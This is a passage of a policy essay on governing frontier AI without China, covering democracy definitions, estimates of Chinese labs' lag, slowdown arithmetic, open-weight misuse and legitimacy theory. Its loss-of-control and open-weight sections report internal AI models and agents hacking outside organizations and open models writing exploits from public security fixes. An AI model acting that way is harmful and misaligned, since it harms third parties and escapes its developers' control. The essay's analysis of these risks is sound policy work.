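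The paper combines a claim about procedure with one about results. On procedure, Chinese citizens directly elect deputies to township and county people's congresses, which elect the congresses above them, up to the National People's Congress. Eight smaller parties take part in consultation under the Communist Party's leadership, and officials invite comments on draft laws. On results, the paper says that democracy should solve people's problems and that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic.

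The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that people define democracy in several ways, some of which stress participation or social and economic outcomes. Consultation can also change policy in China. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, invited comments, and issued a noticeably looser version that July. A Chinese company that commented on the draft may have had more influence than most American developers had on the secret framework for testing frontier models.

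The standard reply is that none of these procedures lets citizens replace the people in power. The Communist Party's leading role is in the constitution, the smaller parties accept it, and nobody may organize a party to challenge it. Voters elect representatives directly only at the lowest levels, where officials can keep independent candidates off the ballot. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and the Communist Party cannot lose one. Consultation under these conditions ranks at the bottom of the Democracy Levels scale, because the government decides what to ask and what to do with the answers.

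Free opposition also matters to the claim about results. In some international surveys, a larger share of Chinese than of American respondents call their own country democratic. This might reflect satisfaction with the government's performance, but people who could be punished for criticism may not answer honestly, and censorship hides failures that would change their minds. If a country's people are to judge whether it is democratic, as the white paper proposes, they need to be free to say that it isn't and to act on that judgment.

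V-Dem also measures participation and deliberation separately from elections. It ranks China 172nd of 179 countries on participation and 152nd on deliberation, so China does badly even on the qualities the white paper emphasizes. China's government would object that foreign academics designed these measures, but the reply about removal doesn't depend on them, since anyone can check whether the law allows an opposition party to compete for national power.

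The word "democratic" excludes no state unless the standard defines it. China lists democracy among its official "core socialist values", and its government could sign a declaration reserving AI decisions for democratic institutions without changing how it governs. A standard meant to exclude one-party states must require that citizens be able to form opposition parties, criticize the government and remove it in a contested election.

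## What rules made only by democracies leave uncovered

Rules made only by democracies do not bind China's labs. How much this matters depends on how close those labs are to the frontier and on what they would do if labs in democracies slowed down.

### How far Chinese labs trail

Three organizations publish the most useful estimates. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests on Chinese models. Its July *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing lab formerly called Zhipu. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The newest cyber figure, from October, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

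| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese models against best American ones, general capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country against best closed ones, general capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
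| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The lag of open-weight models differs from China's lag because OpenAI and Google also publish some weights, and Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own servers. The best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so for now the two lags are close. They would diverge if Chinese labs kept their best models private, which they are starting to do, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

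CAISI's method assigns each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*. The chance of a correct answer is *σ(θ − δ)*, where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting all the results together puts the models on one scale, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

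DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public, and V4 did worse on them. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests generally understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

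Other measures make the gap look much smaller. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. A week later, the two government institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which showed that the model was still well behind at breaking into computers. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

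In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the US lead over China at only 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares scores on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's best model got 81.1 and Anthropic's got 83.4, and it cannot be converted into months. The gap also looks smaller because both scores are high, even though DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

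In the latest forecast, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November that the gap could instead grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Most of the 2026 evidence fits a range of four to eight months.

All these estimates measure how long ago American labs had the capability that Chinese labs have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that labs release models only every few weeks or months, so the estimate also depends on whether the analyst compares a Chinese model with the nearest American one above it, the nearest below it, or a fitted trend line. Someone planning a slowdown needs to know instead how long Chinese labs would take to reach today's American level if American labs stopped advancing. That could take longer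 than the measured lag, because Chinese labs have far fewer chips.

The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites through *Fortune*. *China’s AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours, 2026) puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Together these figures would put China's share below 5%, but they may not count the same things, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026).

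### The arithmetic of slowing down alone

Suppose labs in democracies lead by *L* months. They cut their pace to a fraction *s* of normal, while outsiders keep theirs. Each month the democracies make *s* months of progress and the outsiders make one, so the lead shrinks by 1 − *s*. After *t* months it is:

*lead = L − (1 − s)t*

If the democracies stop completely for 12 months, *s* is zero and they lose 12 months. A lead of 4 months becomes a deficit of 8, and a lead of 7 becomes a deficit of 5. Slower progress costs less than a full stop:

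| Lead at the start | After a year's full stop | After a year at half pace | After a year at three-quarters pace | Time until the lead is gone at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −8 | −2 | +1 | 8 months |
| 7 months | −5 | +1 | +4 | 14 months |
| 12 months | 0 | +6 | +9 | 24 months |

Amodei relies on the same reasoning when he writes that the lead of American companies limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one. Each wait would cause a delay of at most two or three months, if no other work advanced in the meantime. A four-month lead could accommodate one such delay but not two.

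The formula assumes that a month of progress is always worth the same. If AI systems speed up research, the leader could gain more capability in one month than it used to gain in six. A short lead would then be worth much more, and so would the lead lost in a slowdown.

### Would outsiders keep their pace?

The formula also assumes that Chinese labs would progress as usual whatever American labs did. There are good reasons to expect them to slow down too. If *r* is the outsiders' pace during the slowdown, as a fraction of their usual pace, the lead becomes *L − (r − s)t*. If democracies go at half pace for a year and outsiders slow to 80%, the democracies lose 3.6 months instead of 6, so a 4-month lead would just survive.

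The first is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Labs often do this legitimately, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it built its open model Olmo 3. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. A report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic and the committee both want tougher measures against China, but 80,000 Hours, which wants AI development to slow down, also reports that the copying matters a great deal. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect Chinese labs to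 be about 13 months behind, but they are six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap.

These figures greatly affect the result. If American labs stopped completely for a year, the simple formula would turn their 6.5-month lead into a 5.5-month deficit. But distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher's level much more easily than it can take the student past it. If Chinese labs could pass the frontier only with their own computing power, and that power alone would leave them 13 months behind, they would need about 13 months to pass a frontier that stood still, so the two sides would be roughly level after a year.

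This is an extreme case, because a lab that has caught up by copying can build on what it has. The true result probably lies between parity and a deficit of 5.5 months. Distillation also works on models already on sale, so a pause in training would not interrupt it for the first few months. Chinese labs would close the gap about as fast as the formula predicts, and then find it harder to move ahead.

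Chips are the second reason. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them abroad. American rules prohibit selling the best chips to Chinese companies but, until recently at least, let those companies use the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers and planned to fly home with it. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Governments in a coalition can therefore affect *r* as well as *s*, although a slowdown could have the opposite effect, because manufacturers would look for other customers if American labs bought fewer chips.

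Published research is the third connection and the hardest to measure. Chinese labs have learned from decades of open Western work, and DeepSeek publishes methods that American labs can study. If Western labs published less during a slowdown, outsiders would lose some ideas, but Chinese engineers have themselves made important advances in getting more out of fewer chips.

The formula is best treated as close to a worst case for a slowdown of a few months, and as too pessimistic for a long one.

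### Misuse of open weights

A coalition's rules have the least effect on models that an outsider has already published. The developer cannot recall the copies, and UK AISI explains that anyone can remove a copy's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it, including on a computer in London or Chicago.

The safeguards on Chinese open models are also weak in places. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working exploits step by step without an openly malicious purpose. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had helped Firefox's developers repair far more bugs than usual that spring,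 so faster repair can give attackers with an open model more fixes to turn into attacks.

A coalition can reduce this risk in two ways, though neither stops an outsider from publishing a model. It can repair its own systems in the time before open models catch up, which UK AISI describes as a short preparation window for defenders. It can also slow the arrival of new dangerous capabilities in closed frontier models, from which open models partly learn.

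Democracies do not yet fully regulate Chinese open models even on their own territory. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the White House exempted these models from its secret review framework after technology companies objected. American models therefore face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. The House committee found that American companies widely use Chinese models and that much of this use is hard to track.

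Restricting open models would make them harder to use for defense. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can stop millions of attacks. A critic replies that attackers adapt in a week, faster than a hospital can. The critic's argument is stronger, at least for organizations without skilled security staff.

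### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Coalition rules can reduce this risk considerably without China, because labs in democracies build the most capable systems. The best-known warning signs so far also came from American labs. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organizations. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders probably fear American labs more than their own, since they believe they have their own under control.

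A rough calculation shows how much risk rules made only by democracies could remove and how much would remain. Let *p* be the chance that a lab inside the coalition causes a catastrophe over some period, and *q* the chance that an outsider does. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, which makes the total 14.5%. If strict rules cut *p* to 1%, the total falls to about 6%. No rule inside the coalition can bring it below the 5% risk from the outsider.

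However, the rules could also change *q*. If a slowdown let less careful labs take the lead and *q* rose to about 14%, the whole benefit would disappear. This is why people who agree about the danger disagree about whether to slow down alone. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The July incidents are hard to reconcile with "carefully", but there is some evidence that Chinese labs test less. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. However, labs may run evaluations they don't publish, and Anthropic competes with these labs.

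Coalition members can reduce *q* without anyone's agreement by publishing their research on controlling AI. The Center for American Progress recommends this even if China does not reciprocate, because Chinese labs could build the methods into their own models. Publishing would not work for every technique, since some control research also makes models more useful, which helps a competitor catch up.

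### Military use

Restricting military use of AI within the coalition may not change how states outside it behave, and can leave members worse off. If democracies ban their armies from using autonomous weapons, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can still use them. Anthropic says that the PLA is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The House committee devotes an annex to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Some of the evidence is classified, so the public cannot check all of it.

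Limits on a member's own army are still worth having because they can prevent accidents, protect civilians and stop a government from using military AI against its own citizens, whatever China does. But reducing the danger from a foreign army will require defences, control over supplies or an agreement with its government.

Amodei claims that with a lead in AI, China could militarily dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need competitive weapons but considers the claim incomplete, because a better model is not enough to win a war. Someone still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say what the capability is, how large it is, and why the other side could not counter it. This is a fair demand, though it is easier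 to meet for cyberattacks than for drones, since cyberattacks need little manufacturing.

Bauschard also warns against a very large American lead. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or attack American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. A coalition that widens its lead to make itself safe could therefore make a conflict more likely.

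### How far European and Chinese law already reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents and answers to regulators. Publishing weights for download can count as placing a model on the market. If a developer clearly excludes Europe from the model's distribution, the duties can fall on the European company that builds the model into its product.

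Chinese labs that want European customers have to follow rules that China had no part in making. But developers of open-source models don't have to appoint a representative or complete some of the paperwork, unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took about half of that, while GPT-5 took more than six times the threshold. Newer Chinese models may well exceed it, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Still, a computing threshold is poorly suited to labs that use distillation to reduce the computing power they need.

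European law also applies only to AI that reaches the European market. The Commission has no say over a model that a Chinese lab develops for its own research or for the PLA, and a lab with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine if it is willing to lose its customers there. The AI Act makes a European hospital less likely to buy an unsafe product, but it does not reduce the risk of a criminal using one to attack the hospital.

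China's government regulates its own labs, mainly through rules on what reaches the Chinese public. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Rules on deepfakes and generative AI followed in 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, many of them political or commercial, such as undermining the socialist system or infringing copyright. A model has to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse.

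These rules give the Chinese state practice in testing models before release, which the United States has only recently begun, but they leave the most important gaps open. The 2023 measures exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, and the content tests provide little evidence of whether a model can write an exploit. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, although less often than other Chinese models.

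This could change quickly, because the Chinese Communist Party can order a lab to stop without waiting for a legislature. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict its open models if they became a security problem. China's leaders have a selfish reason to mean what Xi said, since an AI system that caused chaos across the country would also threaten the party's rule.

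A small gap between China and the United States might make both more willing to agree on limits. When neither side expects to win, each gains more from making the other stop. The Cold War offers some support for this. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries signed their first treaties limiting strategic arms in 1972, once they were roughly equal. Anthropic believes instead that productive talks are most likely when the American advantage is large. It hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and use it as leverage.

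A country far behind may see an agreement as a way to keep it behind, as the Soviet Union did. But when two countries are close, a few months of cheating could decide who leads, so an agreement needs stricter verification. One historical case cannot settle whether a wide gap or a narrow one would make an AI agreement harder to reach.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Senior American officials treat China's likely behaviour as a decisive reason not to slow AI development. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins".

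Critics have answered each step of the argument against a US slowdown. The argument is that China will keep going whatever the United States does, so it will take the lead if the United States slows down, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of continuing at full speed.

Nobody has properly tested the assumption that China will not cooperate. The Center for American Progress observes that Bessent's objection depends on it, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind. A week or so earlier, Chinese state television had published conditions for talks, asking for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition, and for proof that American rules bind American companies. A state broadcaster's post commits the government to little and may be propaganda, but it is some reason to ask whether China would cooperate before assuming that it won't. China's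 government could also defend its own labs by saying that the Americans won't pause, and it could currently quote a US cabinet member to support that.

The second step does not establish Bessent's conclusion. A lead of several months rules out a long unilateral pause, but it allows a short one or a modest slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after the July incidents and largely resumed once they had better safeguards, and Chinese labs did not overtake them. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he still wants to slow down within the limit set by the current lead.

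In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how big the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that people who fear losing the race treat every Chinese strength as a sign that China is about to win, even when the strength has little to do with frontier models.

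China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Qian is right that these advantages would hardly matter during a slowdown of a few months, but they might matter more over several years.

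Her objection suggests a remedy. Officials who say the lead is too small to slow down could state in advance how large it would have to be, on which measure, and who would measure it. A law could then allow a slower pace while the lead stayed above, say, six months, and suspend it when the lead fell below three. People could dispute the figures, but officials could no longer raise the required lead each time American labs reached it.

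80,000 Hours points out that some of the people who warn most loudly about the race have also helped China to compete. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" while asking to sell it more chips, and Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Like Amodei's conflict of interest, this is a reason to treat the advice with caution, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

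Bauschard's reply concerns the third step. Amodei worries that advanced AI could escape human control when he writes about safety, but he assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese government when he writes about China. If nobody can control such a system, it matters less which country builds it first, and both governments have reason to worry about the race. If governments can control it, a Chinese lead is more frightening and the case for slowing down is weaker. Most people think both outcomes are possible, so they have to compare the two risks, which they can't do just from the claim that China won't pause.

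## What is owed to people whose governments are excluded

A coalition of democracies that keeps China's government out of its rule-making also leaves out about 1.4 billion people who never chose that government in a contested election. They may lose work to AI systems, rely on AI for medical advice, and suffer in any accident big enough to cross a border. They are not to blame for their government's lack of a democratic mandate, so that lack seems a poor reason to deny them a say, though nobody has a good way of giving them one.

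### A dilemma in four premises

Four plausible premises produce the problem:

- Premise 1: Everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it.
- Premise 2: Decisions about frontier AI significantly affect people in every country.
- Premise 3: In international decisions, people have a say only through their states.
- Premise 4: A state can carry its people's say only if it is accountable to them.
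- Conclusion: People under undemocratic governments should have a say in decisions about frontier AI, but cannot have one.

An undemocratic government that votes on an international rule speaks for people who never authorized it, but denying it a vote leaves those people with no one to speak for them. Over a third of the world's population lives in China and India, both of which V-Dem classes as autocracies.

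Critics have disputed all four premises. Rejecting any one of them avoids the dilemma, but each rejection has a drawback.

| Rejected premise | What follows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only people whom a rule binds need a say in it | A coalition may ignore foreigners whom its decisions harm |
| 2 | Only some AI decisions need a worldwide say | Someone has to sort the decisions, probably the coalition itself |
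| 3 | Assemblies, civil society or experts can carry people's say | Few of these bodies have a mandate from the people they speak for |
| 4 | Some undemocratic governments may speak for their people | Dissenters in those countries still have no say |

Someone who accepts all four has to conclude that even a well-run coalition of democracies would not be fully legitimate.

### Being affected and being bound

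Premise 1 is the all-affected principle, which goes back to a maxim of Roman private law that everyone must approve what touches everyone. In a 2007 article, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that nobody can list the people a decision affects without knowing the options, and that the options depend on who takes part. If only a model's users vote on its safeguards, for example, they may never consider whether the lab should have built it. Goodin concluded that a consistent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving the whole world a vote on everything.

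*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then fails at its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of democratic units. This objection matters less for frontier AI because, if premise 2 is right, the decisions affect everyone and there is no boundary to draw.

Goodin addresses the practical side in his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024). Neighbours used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another, so it made sense for them to decide things together. Now that people and states can do so much to others far away, living close together is no longer a good guide to who should vote together. Goodin would create a higher tier of government with limited powers, where everyone whom states affect or bind across borders has a vote. Local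 matters would stay with local voters, so Chinese citizens would not vote for the US Congress.

Goodin's argument for one vote per person would apply poorly to an authority that dealt only with frontier AI. He argues that representatives decide many different matters, so people's stakes roughly even out, but he admits that this may not work for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes an alternative in which each person's influence is proportional to their stake. But people have an incentive to exaggerate their own stakes, and forecasts about AI differ too much for anyone else to measure those stakes reliably. The voting rule would make a large difference. With one vote per person, people in China would have about 17% of the world's votes and Americans about 4%. With one vote per UN member state, each country would have about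 0.5%.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which holds that only people bound by a rule should have a say in making it. Its supporters argue that coercion needs a special justification. If a coalition limits its own labs' training runs, a programmer in Shenzhen may have to wait longer for a better model, but on this view the coalition owes her no vote because it hasn't ordered her to do anything.

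Goodin replies that this principle would also give many foreigners a vote, because states increasingly apply their laws to people abroad. Most states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism, wherever they do it. The EU's AI Act also binds Chinese developers who offer their models in Europe. The American order on Fable 5 is harder to classify, because it bound Anthropic but cut off foreign users. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle is best treated as a subset of the all-affected principle, since being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it.

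A narrower version of the all-affected principle is more useful to someone drafting a rule. In another chapter of Fung and Gray's volume, the political theorist Mark Warren counts only effects on people's ability to develop their lives and govern them together with others. People have a stronger claim when these effects are stronger. A student in Chengdu would have almost no claim over the tone of an American chatbot, but a serious one over a training run that could end in loss of control. Warren's version is more convincing than the all-subjected principle for catastrophic risks. If an escaped AI system shut down a hospital in Accra, it would not have subjected the patients to any law, but they would still have had an interest in whether anyone built it.

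Premise 2 is true of only some decisions. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that equal votes are appropriate when people have roughly equal stakes in a common set of decisions, and that the world as a whole does not meet this condition. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, agrees that affected interests do not by themselves require global democracy, but for a different reason. He thinks countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens can treat each other justly only under a common legal order that substantially erodes sovereignty.

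That was a judgement about the world in 2016. Loss of control and severe misuse of AI could harm people everywhere at once, so the dependence is already deep for these risks. Default settings and most product rules affect people abroad much less, and a national parliament can decide them without wronging anyone in China.

### When a government's consent counts

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane published the best-known standard for the legitimacy of international institutions in 2006. Karlsson Schaffer, a critic of the standard, summarizes it in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010) as the ongoing consent of democratic states, substantive criteria such as respect for basic human rights, and conditions that let people get the information they need to judge the institution. Buchanan and Keohane argued that the consent of states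 is not enough to make an institution legitimate, but they also thought it unrealistic to hold international institutions to the democratic standards that apply within a state.

Buchanan and Keohane do not require the consent of undemocratic states because those governments' agreement is poor evidence that their people agree. They also worry about weak states that sign because the alternative is worse, as many poor countries did in the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994. Consent has to be ongoing, and one way to check that it continues is to have states reaffirm the treaty periodically.

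A coalition of democracies could pass this test without China's consent, but its own members' approval would not be enough. Democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners, who cannot vote them out, so people in China would depend largely on the test's other conditions for protection. A coalition that set its safety thresholds in secret would fail, because outsiders could not judge whether it was ignoring risks to them. Publishing the thresholds would let people in China object to the risk, but not help decide how much risk to accept.

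John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), accepted some undemocratic governments as representatives of their people. His example was an imaginary Muslim state, Kazanistan, which he called a "decent hierarchical people". Its citizens don't have equal political rights, but it does not attack other countries, it protects basic human rights, and its officials consult every group and give dissenters a serious answer. Rawls thought liberal peoples should treat such a society as an equal member in good standing, partly because contempt from abroad makes reform less likely.

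China's government would have difficulty meeting Rawls's conditions. It imprisons dissenters rather than answering them, and in 2022 the UN human rights office found that its treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Rawls's standard could admit other governments that fail a democracy index, so a coalition that followed him would test for human rights and genuine consultation instead of elections. But he gives standing to peoples rather than to individuals. If a citizen of Kazanistan, his hypothetical country, disagreed with her government's AI policy, the government would consult her but could still vote against her view.

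Christiano defends state consent as the normal basis of international law, provided that states negotiate under fair conditions and represent their people reasonably well. In his work on climate change, he argues that a state may bargain over the terms but may not reasonably refuse all cooperation on a goal that morality requires, such as preventing a global catastrophe. On this view, China or the United States could fairly reject a treaty that kept its labs permanently behind the other's, but not every measure to limit the risk of losing control of AI.

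Lefkowitz thinks institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. An inspection system that prevented AI disasters would have a claim to outsiders' cooperation too. That claim depends on evidence that the system works, which will be hard to provide if its rules leave out Chinese labs.

Premise 4 survives these objections in a weaker form. An undemocratic government can't consent to a risk on its people's behalf, but it can report what they need, and it shares some of their interests, including avoiding a deadly accident.

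### Whether companies can fill the gap

The labs have users in most countries and could consult them without going through any government. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that this would not solve the problem, because the people affected must also help choose the goals. In their view, judging AI rules only by whether they prevent bad outcomes assumes that somebody has already decided which outcomes matter.

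"The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies" distinguishes "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". A democratic agent makes decisions on behalf of others because those people authorized it. Voters can give this authority directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or a body they elected can delegate it. An agent of democracy only strengthens values such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. A lab that published its safety tests could be an agent of democracy. It would not become a democratic agent even if it accurately passed on its users' opinions, because the users never gave it authority to represent them.

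Erman and Furendal are more hopeful about bodies with moral authority, and possibly about those with expertise. Their example is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors humanitarian law under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. But many of the states that ratified the conventions are autocracies, so part of that mandate comes from governments that were not democratic agents. Either the example is weaker than it looks, or undemocratic governments can help to authorize a body with a limited and widely accepted job. The second reading seems better, since few people think that ratification by dictatorships deprives the Red Cross of its right to visit prisoners of war.

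### The 118 states outside the main initiatives

Many democracies also lack a seat. In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted which of the 193 member states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Its report, UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives the number that took part in none of them:

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
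|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Total | 193 | 118 |

The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a G7 statement of 2023, and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. A state counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the document, so belonging to the European Union or African Union was not enough.

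The 118 countries that took part in none of the seven initiatives include Ghana and Jamaica, where voters regularly replace their governments. They do not include China, which belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration, or Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed it. Wealth and diplomatic weight explain this pattern better than democracy does. According to the UN body's slides, 9 of the 118 are among the top 60 countries in AI, so lack of relevance to AI does not explain every absence.

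The advisory body's count is limited because it left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were much more inclusive. The body also reported that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, but the number could not have been higher because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. As a UN appointee, the body had an interest in showing that other forums are unrepresentative. Some of the 118 countries were also absent without being excluded, since the OECD principles accept outside supporters.

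Even so, leaving states out affects what the others discuss. The UN report says that major initiatives gave little attention to some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. It accepts that small groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting, but argues that such groups can undermine their own aims, because compatible rules and global safety need wider participation.

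The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) repeats the figure of 118. Experts from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, for an organization based in Beijing. The report also cites an index of 40 countries, only 6 of which had signed all five key declarations on AI safety. It proposes equal participation by countries, with respect for their sovereignty and "AI governance rights". That would help people in Ghana, whose elected government could speak for them, much more than people in China, who did not choose the government that would exercise those rights.

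### Three claimants and three grounds for a seat

Chesterman complains that writers on global AI governance use the word "we" too often. Chesterman searched one 600-page book on the subject and found more than 400 examples, many of which hid differences between the people concerned. Demands to "include China" have the same fault. They can refer to China's government or to people in China, and they often leave out everyone else whom frontier AI affects. Each of these groups might claim a seat because it represents people, because AI rules would bind it, or because it could defeat those rules.

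| Claimant | Represents people | Bound by the rule | Able to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's government | Weakly, since citizens cannot remove it | Yes, if it joins; partly, if the rule restricts trade | Yes, by letting its labs carry on or refusing inspectors |
| People in China | They could speak for themselves, but risk punishment if they criticize the government | Sometimes, as developers or customers | Hardly ever |
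| Everyone else affected | Yes, where they can elect a government | Sometimes | Rarely, unless they host chips, data centres or labs |

China's government is powerful but weak at representing its people. Ghana's government can represent a farmer there, but it could do almost nothing to stop a rule it disliked.

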